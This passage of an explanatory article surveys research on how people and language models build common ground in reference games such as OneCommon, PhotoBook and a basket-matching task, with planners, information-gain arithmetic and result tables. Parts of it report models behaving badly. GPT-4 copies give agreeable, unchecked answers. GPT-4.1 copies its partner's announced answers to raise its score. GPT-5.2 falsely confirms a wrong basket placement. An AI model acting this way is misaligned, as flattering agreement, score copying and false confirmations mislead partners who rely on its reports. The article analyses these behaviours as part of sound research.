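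Chiu and colleagues tested the translation on messages that the system had written, and it recovered the intended meaning of 86.7 percent of them. Generating only the fragments took about 5 seconds per message, while generating the whole program took 18 seconds and was no more accurate. The system writes its messages from three templates, so people's messages are probably harder to translate. In another test, on 20 messages from people, the researchers varied the number of worked examples in GPT-4's prompt. Translations made with five examples agreed with those from the full set of 15 in 99 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for a single example. This shows that five examples are enough for consistent translations, but the test did not check whether the translations were correct.

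Sometimes several sets of dots satisfy the program, as when "a big light dot next to a big dark one" fits two pairs. The system then assumes that the partner means the most compact set, the one that fits inside the smallest circle.

### Three dots, two of them shared

A smaller game shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose the planner sees only three dots, *a*, *b* and *c*, and knows that exactly two of them are shared. The shared dots could be *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, or *b* and *c*, each with a probability of one third.

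The planner measures its uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = − Σ P(*z*) log₂ P(*z*), with the sum running over all possible sets *z*.

Three equally likely sets give log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain(*y*) = H(now) − Σ P(answer to *y*) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the planner considers asking "Do you see dot *a*?" and the partner always answers correctly. In two of the three cases, the answer is "yes", which leaves two equally likely sets and 1 bit of uncertainty. In the third case, the answer is "no", so the shared dots must be *b* and *c*, and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits, so the question gains 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Asking "Do you see at least one of them?" would gain nothing, because the answer is always "yes".

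Now suppose that answers are right only 90 percent of the time. Using Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies the probability of each set by the probability of getting the observed answer if that set were the true one, then rescales so the results add up to one. After a "yes", the sets containing *a* each get 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, and the set without it gets 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033. Dividing each by the total, 0.633, gives the middle column of probabilities below.

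| | Before asking | After "yes" to *a* | After "no" to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dots are *a* and *b* | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.091 |
| Shared dots are *a* and *c* | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.091 |
| Shared dots are *b* and *c* | 0.333 | 0.053 | 0.818 |
| Probability that *a* is shared | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.182 |
| Probability that *b* is shared | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0.909 |

The errors also make the question less informative. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) use a similar planner for the game Battleship and give a formula for the information gained from a yes-or-no question. With an error rate of 0.1, the gain is *h*(0.1 + 0.8*p*) − *h*(0.1), where *p* is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and *h*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with probability *q*. With *p* = 2/3, that is 0.948 − 0.469 = 0.479 bits, about half the gain from a partner who makes no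 errors.

The 2023 system stops asking and proposes a dot when its estimated probability of winning exceeds 0.8. If we use the probability that the best dot is shared as a stand-in for that estimate, the planner in the example starts at 0.667 and has to ask a question. After "yes" it can propose *a*, which is shared with probability 0.947, and after "no" it can propose *b* or *c*, each shared with probability 0.909.

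A stopping rule is necessary because a question can provide information without improving the chance of winning. After a "yes" to *a*, asking about *b* would still gain 0.530 bits, but the probability that the planner's best dot is shared, averaged over the two possible answers, would stay at 0.947. The answer would add information about the whole set of dots, but the game requires only one shared dot.

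In the real game, a question can concern any subset of the seven dots, so the 2022 planner compared 128 possible questions against 128 possible sets of shared dots. This took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

### An honest "yes" about the wrong dot

Ruth and Omar failed because Omar answered honestly about a dot that Ruth couldn't see, not because of the random errors in this example. The 2022 planner allows for such answers by considering dots that only the partner can see. It sorts sizes and shades into three classes each, which makes nine kinds of dot, and assumes that a hidden dot is equally likely to be any of them.

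If four dots are shared, the partner has three that the planner cannot see. The chance that at least one of these is large and black is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30 percent. So if the planner asks about its large black dot, an honest partner who cannot see that dot will still say "yes" about 30 percent of the time. If the dot initially has a 4 in 7 chance of being shared, a "yes" raises this to about 82 percent. Asking about two dots of different kinds is safer, because the partner's three hidden dots include both kinds only about 7 percent of the time. Mentioning which dot is above the other lowers that chance further.

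Chiu, Zhao and colleagues tested how much this helps by removing the hidden dots from the partner model. Two copies of the planner played with four shared dots and exchanged exact codes instead of sentences. The full planner won 85.2 percent of games and the reduced one 77.0 percent. In another test, the planners proposed what to mention next at 2,341 points in human games. The full planner made 43 proposals that a simulated partner would have matched to the wrong dots, and the reduced planner made 153. The 2021 system made 49, but the simulated partner was the planner's own partner model, so its small difference from the full planner is weak evidence that the planner was better.

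None of these tests involved sentences. When the researchers used templates to put the planner's questions into words, people found the resulting sentences too hard to understand. The 2023 system uses much simpler templates. One asks about a pair of dots, another asks about a single new dot next to those already mentioned, and a third proposes a dot.

### Games with people

Chiu and colleagues had their 19 workers play 287 complete games on boards with four shared dots, partnered with the new planner, the 2021 system or another person. They also had each system play 200 games with a copy of itself. For these games they added GPT-4 on its own, with two complete human games in its prompt as examples.

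| | Games won with people (%) | Turns per game | Words per message from the human partner | Games won with a copy (%) | Turns per game with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (2023) | 68.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 84.0 | 4.8 |
| 2021 system | 55.6 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 63.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 with two example games | – | – | – | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| People | 67.6 | 5.0 | 15.1 | – | – |

The planner did about as well with people as people did with each other. Its 13-point lead over the 2021 system is about two standard errors, which is barely enough to rule out chance, and the games are not fully independent because the same few workers played many of them. The evidence for its 20-point lead in self-play is much stronger.

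If the planner's probabilities were accurate, it would win at least 80 percent of the games it chose to end. It did so with a copy of itself but not with people. Some of the games with people ended on the person's proposal, so the comparison is rough, but the planner was probably overconfident about human partners. Two copies define "small" the same way, and each receives exactly the kinds of sentence it writes itself.

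In one game that Chiu and colleagues include in their paper, the planner and a person rejected each other's first five descriptions. The planner asked about three different pairs of dots, and the person said no each time. Each "no" lowered the probability of every set containing that pair. Then the person described a medium grey dot with a smaller, lighter one to its left and slightly below. The planner found this pair, asked whether there was a light dot to the right of it and below, and got a "yes". It proposed the grey dot, and they won. In the 2021 system, a refusal did not lead to a more informative question.

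People wrote much shorter messages to the planner than to each other, with a median length of 4 words compared with 14. If they wrote half of the turns, they also typed fewer words per game, about 27 to the planner and 38 to another person. Chiu and colleagues think the short messages are why the planner's games took more turns. The planner's templates probably encouraged short replies, since a question like "Do you see a pair of dots, where ..." can be answered with just "no". A person who gets that answer might ask what the partner does see, but the planner has no template for that question.

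The players who won most often with other people did better with people than with the planner, though luck exaggerates this gap, as it did for the 2021 system. But the planner won more often with better partners, while the 2021 system's results stayed about the same, so the planner was evidently making some use of what good players told it.

### Why GPT-4 lost four games in five

In 2023, two copies of GPT-4 playing together won 19.0 percent of their games. Two players clicking at random would win 8 percent, and two who silently clicked on the darkest dot would win more than twice as often as GPT-4 did. GPT-4's games were the longest in the table. Chiu and colleagues blame "overly-agreeable responses", in which the copies settled on a dot without checking it properly.

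The three-dot game shows why agreement of this kind is useless. A "yes" is evidence only if the partner would have been less likely to say it had the dot been missing. If the partner says "yes" whatever is on the screen, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all three sets by the same number, the probability for *a* stays at 0.667, and the question yields 0 bits. Further "yes" answers add nothing either. In self-play both partners have the same fault, so neither is likely to catch the other's mistake. A transcript of such a game might still look like successful grounding, with a presentation and an acceptance in every exchange.

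GPT-4 did better in a later experiment, though the two experiments are hard to compare. Haruhisa Iseno and Ryuichiro Higashinaka report 30 games of self-play for each of five GPT-4 agents in the booklet of a 2024 workshop on conversational grounding at the ESSLLI summer school. They don't report how many dots the players shared, which matters because the silent rule wins 40 percent of games with four shared dots and 75 percent with six.

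| What GPT-4 wrote down during the game | Games won (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the conversation | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Dots it was certain about, from both players' viewpoints | 60.0 | 9.4 |
| The same, without what the partner believes about GPT-4's view | 50.0 | 10.4 |
| Dots with probabilities, from both viewpoints | 30.0 | 9.8 |
| The same, without what the partner believes about GPT-4's view | 43.3 | 9.5 |

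The agent with a list of certain beliefs asked more questions about one thing before moving on, whereas the plain agent changed the subject easily. Adding probabilities did not help, perhaps because, as Iseno and Higashinaka suggest, GPT-4 treated everything on the list as certain. With only 30 games each, the difference between 12 wins and 18 could be chance. If the pattern is real, it fits Chiu and colleagues' design, in which an ordinary program does the arithmetic and the language model never handles the probabilities.

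No published work appears to test a 2025 or 2026 language model or vision-language model on OneCommon, and these old scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The most similar recent task is probably the one in *Communicating about Space* (2026). Two partners see different views of one room and chat to find out which of several objects appears in both, and then one of them picks the answer.

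Grand and colleagues tested newer models on a version of Battleship in which a "Captain" who cannot see the ships asks yes-or-no questions or fires shots, and a "Spotter" who sees the whole board answers. GPT-5 matched or beat the average person in both roles and, like people, rarely asked a question whose answer it could already have worked out. Such questions made up 18.5 percent of those asked by Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model. When a program sampled several of its questions and kept the one with the highest expected information gain, the figure fell to 0.2 percent.

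Better questions alone hardly improved the weaker models' shooting, but the models improved a great deal once the program also used the answers to choose shots and decide when to ask. With all of this help, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82 percent of comparisons, up from 8 percent, while choosing questions and shots for GPT-5 gave it no significant benefit. Battleship lacks the main difficulty of OneCommon, though, because the Spotter sees everything the Captain asks about, so an honest and careful "yes" cannot refer to a ship outside the game.

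### What the designers supplied by hand

The 2023 planner did not need thousands of annotated games, but its designers had to write the function for each descriptive word, the prior over sets of dots, the model of how a partner answers, and the three templates. All of these would have to change for a game about photographs or maps. However, the designers can find out why the system proposed a dot by inspecting the program that GPT-4 wrote and the probabilities before and after each answer, whereas the memory vectors of the 2021 system are lists of numbers that are hard to interpret.

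An advantage of fixed thresholds is that "dark" means the same in both windows. In the earlier shade example, Ruth's "dark dot" was a 20, but Omar took it to mean a 45, the darkest he could see. If both players were programs that counted only shades below 33 as dark, Omar's program would find no dark dot and correctly answer "no". Two copies of the planner have this advantage in every game.

People don't use words this way. A person with Omar's three dots may well call the 45 dark, and the planner would then answer that it has no such dot, even though the dot is in plain view. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't address pragmatics, or how context changes what words convey. Grand and colleagues also leave it out, and their models are less accurate as a result. Their best model answered 87.4 percent of context-dependent questions correctly, compared with 91.9 percent for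 people.

A language model could instead judge how well a description fits. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) argues that neither programs nor natural language can capture all of people's concepts. Its shopping assistant also picks questions by expected information gain, but a language model estimates how likely each answer would be for each product. In OneCommon, a similar judgement could replace the threshold for "dark" and take the other dots into account, but the code would no longer show the rule.

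Developers can also train a language model to imitate a planner. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does this with a planner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and asks the most informative question. In its experiments, training on some tasks did not carry over to a task left out of training, so developers still have to build a planner for each new kind of game.

The planner's belief update misses some useful information because the system records a message only as a set of dots plus an answer such as "yes" or "no". In the 2021 game where the system described two large light grey dots, the partner said they had only one, which made the 32 of 128 sets containing both dots improbable. The 2023 planner would probably record that the partner has such a dot, but not that they have only one.

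## Several rounds of play: moving dots and changing photo grids

A OneCommon game ends as soon as both players have clicked, so nothing they agree on has to last. Most conversations go on longer, and two people may have to refer to the same thing again after the scene has changed or one of them has lost sight of it. They still share the memory of what they agreed, but they can't assume it describes what they both see now.

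*Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2021) introduces Dynamic-OneCommon, a version of the game built around this problem.

### Dots that move

The game has up to five rounds. In each one, the dots drift along curves and stop, then the players chat and each choose a dot. Each player has as many dots to choose from as in the original game, and the two players share as many. If they choose the same dot, both windows slide to new positions and the next round begins. If they choose different dots, the game ends. No dot can stay in both windows for more than three choices in a row, so a pair can't win by choosing one dot five times. Players can replay the movements, so they don't have to remember them.

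Winning a round gives the players firmer common ground than any message could. Both know that the game continues only if they clicked on the same dot, so when the second round starts, each knows which dot the other chose and knows that the other knows this too. The start of the second round is thus a basis in Lewis's sense. But the windows have moved. If Ruth and Omar both chose a dark dot, Ruth knows that he saw it in the first round but not whether he can see it now.

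Udagawa and Aizawa collected 5,617 conversations on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Pairs matched their choices 3.31 times on average, and 53.5 percent completed all five rounds. The ten best regular workers averaged 4.24 matches.

| Percentage of choices that matched | 4 shared dots | 5 shared dots | 6 shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OneCommon | 65.8 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| First round | 73.4 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
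| Later rounds, last dot still in both windows | 95.4 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Later rounds, last dot gone from at least one window | 81.7 | 88.4 | 91.6 |

Players did better in the first round than in the original game, probably because movement gave them more to talk about. In a sample of 100 conversations, about a third of the messages described movement, in phrases such as "a small dark one traveling southwest". These phrases are as imprecise as "dark" and "triangle". For example, a player may write "straight down" about a dot whose path curves.

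In later rounds, players can also refer to what they agreed before. They can ask "Still see the same one?" to check whether the last dot is still in both windows, or "same again?" to propose choosing it once more. Someone who had just joined the game couldn't tell which dot "same again?" meant. Messages averaged 5.9 tokens when the last dot was still in both windows, compared with 11.0 in the first round.

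In 63 percent of later rounds, at least one player could no longer see the dot they had agreed on. Some said so directly ("I lost the last one"). One player had lost the light dot but could still see the darker one that had been on its left, which both players had seen, and used it to reach a new agreement. Others just described a new dot and left their partner to infer that they had lost the old one.

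Pairs who had lost their dot still did better than pairs in the first round, by about 8 points with four shared dots. Udagawa and Aizawa conclude that earlier common ground helps people find a new dot. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the later rounds. Only pairs who have won every earlier round reach them, so the weaker pairs have dropped out. When a pair failed in the first round, the researchers could also reuse the board with another pair, so difficult boards are overrepresented among first rounds.

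Even good pairs often fail at least once in a long game. Across all boards, pairs matched in 80.5 percent of first rounds and about 90 percent of later ones. At those rates, a pair would match in all five rounds of a game about 53.5 percent of the time (0.805 × 0.903⁴ = 0.535).

### A model that can repeat but not update

Udagawa and Aizawa adapted their 2020 model to the new game. It takes as input ten still frames of the dots moving and five more of the window sliding, and a recurrent network combines them into one vector per dot. Each dot also has four yes-or-no markers, one of which records whether the model chose that dot in the previous round.

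| Percent | First round | Later rounds, last dot still shared | Later rounds, last dot lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a player's choice: model | 76.4 | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Predicting a player's choice: people | 97.0 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| Matching choices, 4 shared dots: two copies | 46.8 | 99.4 | 48.5 |
| Matching choices, 4 shared dots: two people | 73.4 | 95.4 | 81.7 |
| Matching choices, all boards: model and person | 44.5 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
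| Matching choices, all boards: two people | 80.5 | 96.7 | 86.6 |

Two copies of the model almost never failed when the last dot was still shared, and did better than people. Much of this was due to the marker. Without it, the copies matched in only 85.8 percent of these rounds with four shared dots. The designers had used the marker to give the model the most important piece of established common ground, so the model didn't have to get it from the conversation.

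When the dot they had last agreed on was gone, the copies did about as well as in the first round, so having agreed before apparently didn't help them agree again. With four shared dots, they were 7 to 9 points ahead of players who click the darkest dot without talking.

The model did worse with people than with a copy of itself, averaging 1.00 matched choices per game instead of 1.94. Pairs of people averaged 3.31. Even when the last chosen dot was still in both windows, the model failed with people almost one time in five. A copy will nearly always click on the marked dot again, but a person may prefer another dot or need a reliable answer to "still see the same one?"

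In self-play, copies of the model without any training on the original OneCommon averaged 1.35 matched choices, fewer than copies without access to shade (1.50) or size (1.58). Copies given only the final frame, with no movement, did no worse than the full model (2.02), so in self-play the full model gained nothing from the movements that people mention in a third of their messages. With people, the version without movement matched in 37.0 percent of first rounds, compared with 44.5 percent for the full model. Movement might matter when the partner talks about it, but with 200 games per version the difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

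All the versions wrote fluent messages and finished their games with little visible confusion, so their transcripts gave no warning of the low scores.

### Photo grids that change

In PhotoBook, which Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The PhotoBook Dataset*, the players' photos change from round to round. Each player sees a page of six photos chosen to look alike (all might show a person and a cat, for example). Some photos are on both pages and some on only one. Three on each page are highlighted, and after chatting with the partner, the player marks each of these as common or different. The players then see how they did and move on to a new page. A game has five rounds and uses only 12 photos, so the same ones recur.

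The photos never change, so a name that worked once will work again, but players have to find out in every round who has each photo. In the schedule Haber and colleagues print, both players see photos 1, 2 and 3 in the first round. In the second round, one player sees photo 1 but not 2, the other sees 2 but not 1, and both see 3.

One pair agreed to call a photo "the wine glass dog", after a white dog with a wine glass up to its face. When it came up again, one player wrote "no I don't have the wine glass dog". This "no" is far more informative than Omar's would be in OneCommon, because the player clearly understands the phrase and is saying only that they don't have the photo.

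Haber and colleagues collected 2,506 games, in which players got 28.62 of the 30 labels right on average. The first round took almost three minutes and the fifth about half as long. In a small hand-annotated sample, the first description of a photo averaged 10.0 tokens and the last 5.7, but the number of content words hardly changed (5.2 and 5.1) because players mostly dropped words such as "a", "with" and "is". They also introduced fewer new content words with each round.

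One player asks about a boy in a teal shirt who is holding a bear in a red shirt. By the third mention, the description has become "Teal shirt boy?" In another game, "a strange bike with two visible wheels in the back" becomes "strange". Someone given only that word could not find the right photo, except perhaps by luck, but the partner has seen the longer descriptions.

Such shortening makes the later descriptions harder for a model to interpret. Haber and colleagues trained a simple model to find the photo under discussion, with and without the earlier descriptions from the same game. Only the version with this history could tell which photo "strange" referred to. Over the whole test set, though, the earlier descriptions raised the F-score (which combines precision and recall) only from 64.9 to 65.4. Both versions did worse the more often the players had mentioned a photo.

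### Learning to shorten from examples

Takmaz, Giulianelli and colleagues (2020), in *Refer, Reuse, Reduce*, trained models to write such descriptions. They extracted 41,340 descriptions from PhotoBook and linked those of the same photo in the same game into 16,525 chains. They compared a model that saw only the six photos on the page with one that could also attend to the most recent description of the target photo.

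The model without the earlier description used 13.7 tokens for a first mention and 13.6 for a later one. The model with it used 11.3 and 7.2, close to the players' own 11.3 and 8.3. It could also form compounds as people do, writing "basket lady" after a player had written "lady with basket". But when a player had called someone "headband guy", the model wrote "tattoo guy". The man does have a tattoo, but nobody in that game had mentioned it, so a partner would have to work out whether this was a new person. Brennan and Clark would call this breaking a conceptual pact.

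Takmaz and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, which had to pick the right photo out of six. It picked correctly for 92.2 percent of the history-based model's later descriptions, compared with 60.9 percent for the model without history and 88.7 percent for people. Despite its higher score, the history-based model was not better than people at describing photos. It used 760 different words on the test set where people used 2,332, and a listener trained on the same data is probably more accurate with common words. The listener also saw the speaker's page, which always contained the target, so it never had to answer that it didn't have the photo. In PhotoBook, players have to find out whether their partner has the photo.

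### Pairs of vision-language models

Takmaz and colleagues' models only wrote single descriptions. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models play PhotoBook from written instructions, each with a copy of itself. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, all old models by now. Each pair played the same 50 games, shortened to three rounds, so the two players had a combined 18 labels to get right per game.

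| | Correct labels (of 18) | Words per game | Messages per game | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74.1 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 14.7 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15.5 | 52 |

Two players flipping coins would get 9 labels right on average. People scored 7.6 above that, GPT-4.1 6.0 above and Claude 3.6 above. GPT-4.1 comes within two points of people, but the gap is proportionally larger when scores are measured from chance.

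People sent about four messages per label, while GPT-4.1 sent fewer than one. A GPT-4.1 player typically described its photos at length, and its partner replied with descriptions of its own. In Clark and Brennan's terms, these dialogues had much presentation and little acceptance. Some of the difference comes from the rules, because Haber and colleagues asked their players to describe only one photo per message and the models' prompt did not. That rule doesn't explain why the models used more than twice as many words in two cases out of three.

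Imai and colleagues also found that people's scores rose across rounds while their words and messages fell sharply. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose too, but those of GPT-4.1 and Claude fell, possibly because their long messages had accumulated in the context. Two of the three models used more words in the second round than in the first.

To measure word reuse, the researchers counted how many words in each description were new compared with the previous description of the same photo. The rate of new words fell fastest for people, more slowly for Claude and GPT-4o-mini, and more slowly still for GPT-4.1, the highest-scoring model. These results are approximate because the automatic method for finding descriptions in the models' messages found only 55 percent of them, though what it found was almost always correct.

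Another measure was CLIPScore, which uses a separate model to rate how well a text fits a picture. The researchers found no relation between how well the descriptions fitted the photos and how many labels were correct. People's descriptions fitted the photos worst, and the fit declined with every round, yet people got the most labels right. For example, "strange" is a poor caption for a photo of a bike, but it works well between two people who have already talked about that bike.

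The fourth measure was the distance between the distribution of a model's whole conversations and that of people's. GPT-4o-mini was closest to people at 39 percent, while GPT-4.1, which ranked first by score, was at 62 and Claude was at 63.

### Points from copying

Part of GPT-4.1's score came from copying answers rather than comparing photos. Sometimes one player announced its answers before the end of a round, such as "common, different, common", and its partner changed its own answers to match. This is usually a mistake, because the second player's photos are different. But there are only eight possible lists, and in 56 of the 150 rounds the correct list was the same for both players. In those rounds a player could get full marks by copying.

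Imai and colleagues compared rounds in which the two lists were the same with rounds in which they differed. People scored less than 0.1 points more when the lists matched, so those rounds are not inherently easier. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more, out of a possible 6. Given its average, that means about 5.7 points when the lists matched and 4.6 when they differed. At the lower rate, it would have scored about 13.8 in a full game, roughly as much as GPT-4o-mini. This probably underestimates GPT-4.1, because copying lowers its score when the lists differ. But its average of 15.0 also includes the rounds in which copying raises it.

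PhotoBook thus sometimes rewards the agreeable behaviour that made GPT-4 lose at OneCommon.

The researchers then wrote a new prompt that told the models, among other things, not to reveal their provisional answers. GPT-4.1's advantage in the matching rounds fell from 1.10 to 0.26 points, and it now used fewer words and messages as the rounds went on, though the decline was less steep than people's. The behaviour depended heavily on the instructions, so the original scores may reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability.

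### Words that would suit any partner

More recent models succeed more often, which makes the score even less informative about how they succeed. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people in a tangram game. Both players saw the same board of 20 shapes, so only the identity of the target was hidden. GPT-5 pairs found the target in 95.0 percent of rounds and human pairs in 99.8 percent.

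People needed about five messages per shape at the start and two by the middle of the game. Near the end, they used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start. GPT-5 needed two messages throughout and kept about 90 percent of its words. Where people came up with "the batman", GPT-5 wrote a phrase such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

GPT-5 partners did use many of the same words, which could look like entrainment. To check, Wang and colleagues made artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from a different pair that was discussing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. The players in an artificial pair had never talked to each other, so any words they shared must have come from the shape, the task or the model's habits.

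Among people, the odds that a message contained shared wording were about seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial pairs, whose members had never talked to each other. For GPT-5, the rates were nearly the same, at 97.9 percent of messages in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial ones.

The test has a weakness because GPT-5's messages were long, averaging about 59 tokens compared with about 7 for people. Two long descriptions of the same shape almost certainly share some words, so the measure cannot show any extra agreement between real partners. When the researchers counted how much wording the agents shared over time, they found a modest difference between real and artificial pairs. The GPT-5 games were also shorter, because a session ended whenever the describing agent gave away the target's label. The agents mentioned each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for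 people, so they had fewer chances to settle on a short name. But people had already begun to shorten their descriptions at the second mention.

The long descriptions aren't obviously a failure under Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort, because a model can write another fifty words with almost no effort. A description that would work for any stranger will also work for this partner, so the pair can meet the grounding criterion without relying on its history. That strategy is harder to defend when the partner is a person who has to read everything. It also did badly in the later rounds of Wang and colleagues' game, where most of GPT-5's errors occurred.

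Developers can train a model to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model write four descriptions of the same picture and a listener model guess the picture from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess. When the speaker played with people, its messages about photographs became up to 41 percent shorter over a game, while the listeners' accuracy rose. People also responded faster to these messages than to those of a model trained only for correct guesses, whose messages grew 7 percent longer. Speaker and listener saw the same four pictures in these games, so the training did not cover short names for things the partner can't see.

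Explicit instructions can have a similar effect on newer models. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) report that pairs of GPT-5.5 instances cut their descriptions to a word or two when told to, and still placed 97.5 percent of the pictures correctly. When the prompt only asked them to be informative and concise, their descriptions stayed wordy.

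## People and GPT-5.2 matching pictures of baskets

The GPT-5.5 pairs that cut their descriptions to two or three words were copies of one model that had been instructed to be brief, and a label that works between copies may mean little to a person. To test how a model does with a human partner, Zeng and colleagues ran the 1986 card-matching task with photographs of baskets. They used people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as director and matcher, in all four combinations.

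### The task

The director sees 12 baskets in a numbered order and describes them one at a time by typed chat. The matcher has the same 12 mixed with extras and has to put the right basket in each slot. There are 4 extras in the written account of the task but 6 in the pictures and prompts, for a total of 18 baskets. Either player can write as much as they like, and the matcher can ask questions and move baskets already placed. A game has four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and the players keep their roles.

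The matcher always has every basket the director describes, so their views differ less than in OneCommon. But the matcher also has extra baskets that the director cannot see, so "the round one with a dark handle" may fit one basket on the director's screen and two on the matcher's.

Zeng and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and told them their partner would be either a person or an AI, without saying which. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly. After dropping invalid sessions, they had 89 pairs, which included 103 people.

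### Only pairs of people got better

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round | Change in turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | +11 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | −25 | +0.2 |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 | −129 | −5.7 |

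The changes in accuracy are the slopes of straight lines fitted through the four rounds. Pairs of people passed 90 percent accuracy by the fourth round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 started higher but fell from 92.2 percent to 90.1, 84.4 and 76.6. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round. At that rate, a pair that started at 85 percent would end with fewer than five of the 12 baskets right. When a person directed an AI matcher, accuracy started low and stayed low, and the drop of 1.1 points per round is too small to distinguish from zero.

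GPT-5.2 pairs wrote about 1,400 words in every round, or 116 per basket. Pairs of people wrote about a third as many in their first round, and their totals then fell steeply. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher had the longest conversations. Their totals also fell, but the decrease of 129 words per round in the table is not statistically significant.

The researchers also measured the share of content words in each description that had appeared in the previous round's description of the same basket. The share was above 50 percent for pairs of people and at least 60 percent for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the share started at the human level and then dropped by about 10 percentage points per round, so the director kept using new words for baskets it had already described.

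High reuse alone isn't evidence of agreement, as Wang and colleagues showed with their artificial tangram pairs, and the basket study has no such control. The evidence for agreement is stronger for the human pairs because their descriptions also got shorter. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round and finished the game in 28 minutes with two errors.

People rated the capability of their human partners at about 4.7 on a five-point scale and that of GPT-5.2 at about 2.7. They also rated how human their partner seemed from 0 to 100, with averages of 77 for people and 13 for GPT-5.2.

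### The basket with the thin band

In one game GPT-5.2 directs and a person matches. One target is a round brown wicker bucket with a dark arched handle and a thin band under the rim. The matcher's pool also contains a very similar basket. When GPT-5.2 describes the target, the person replies that two baskets fit, one of them a little lighter with a larger band. GPT-5.2 answers that the target is the darker one with the narrower band, and the person places it correctly. Both players now have evidence of the second basket and have agreed on how to tell the two apart.

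In round two, GPT-5.2 mentions the thin band again but leaves out the comparison with the lighter basket. The person has to start over, and it takes four messages about the band and the body of the basket before they write "done". They get it right again. A human pair who had struggled with the same two baskets simply called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time".

In round three, GPT-5.2 should describe this bucket for position 7, but it describes a basket shaped like a cat's head. The person finds that basket, writes "done", and is wrong. They could not have detected the error from the message, because the cat basket is in their pool. In round four, GPT-5.2 describes a rectangular basket that the person has already placed, and the person says so. A director should then look again, since no basket has two positions. GPT-5.2 instead answers "Got it" and tells the person that the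 rectangular basket is correct for the current position.

The director has two faults in this game. In round two, it fails to use what the matcher's question revealed. In rounds three and four, it loses its place in the grid, which has little to do with common ground. A basket counts as correct only in its own slot, so a matcher who understands every description still loses points if the director goes through the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues blame both faults for the collapse, but they have not counted how many errors each one caused.

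It is also unclear why human matchers did so much worse than AI matchers with the same director. One possible reason is that the AI matcher repeated every description and slot number back, which gave the director a record of its place in the task, whereas people typed "done". Zeng and colleagues also saw an AI matcher place the right basket after receiving a description of the wrong one, which they call inexplicable. It must have been luck or some clue in the set-up.

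### What GPT-5.2 could remember

A person in round three remembers what the baskets looked like in round one. GPT-5.2 had the text of the earlier rounds but no longer had the pictures. The message with each new picture also included the false statement that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although another line in the same prompt said that the baskets had only changed places. A model that followed the false line had no reason to reuse a name.

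Zeng and colleagues corrected this in their later paper on prompting. They kept the picture from every past round in the model's input, with the right and wrong placements marked, and told the model that the same baskets recur. They ran 40 five-round games in which copies of either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 played each other, with ten games for each combination of model and prompt.

Accuracy was now high in all four combinations. GPT-5.2 lost some accuracy when told to be brief, but it still placed 92.5 percent of the baskets correctly in round five, compared with 76.6 percent in round four of the first study. The decline among AI pairs was therefore probably due largely to the set-up, although several other details changed at the same time. The first study's conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground" now looks too strong. Nobody has repeated the corrected version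 with human partners, so the 15-point drop remains unexplained.

The wordiness survived the correction:

| Average words per round | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise but informative" | 1,251 | 710 |
| "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", one or two words in later rounds | 465 | 173 |

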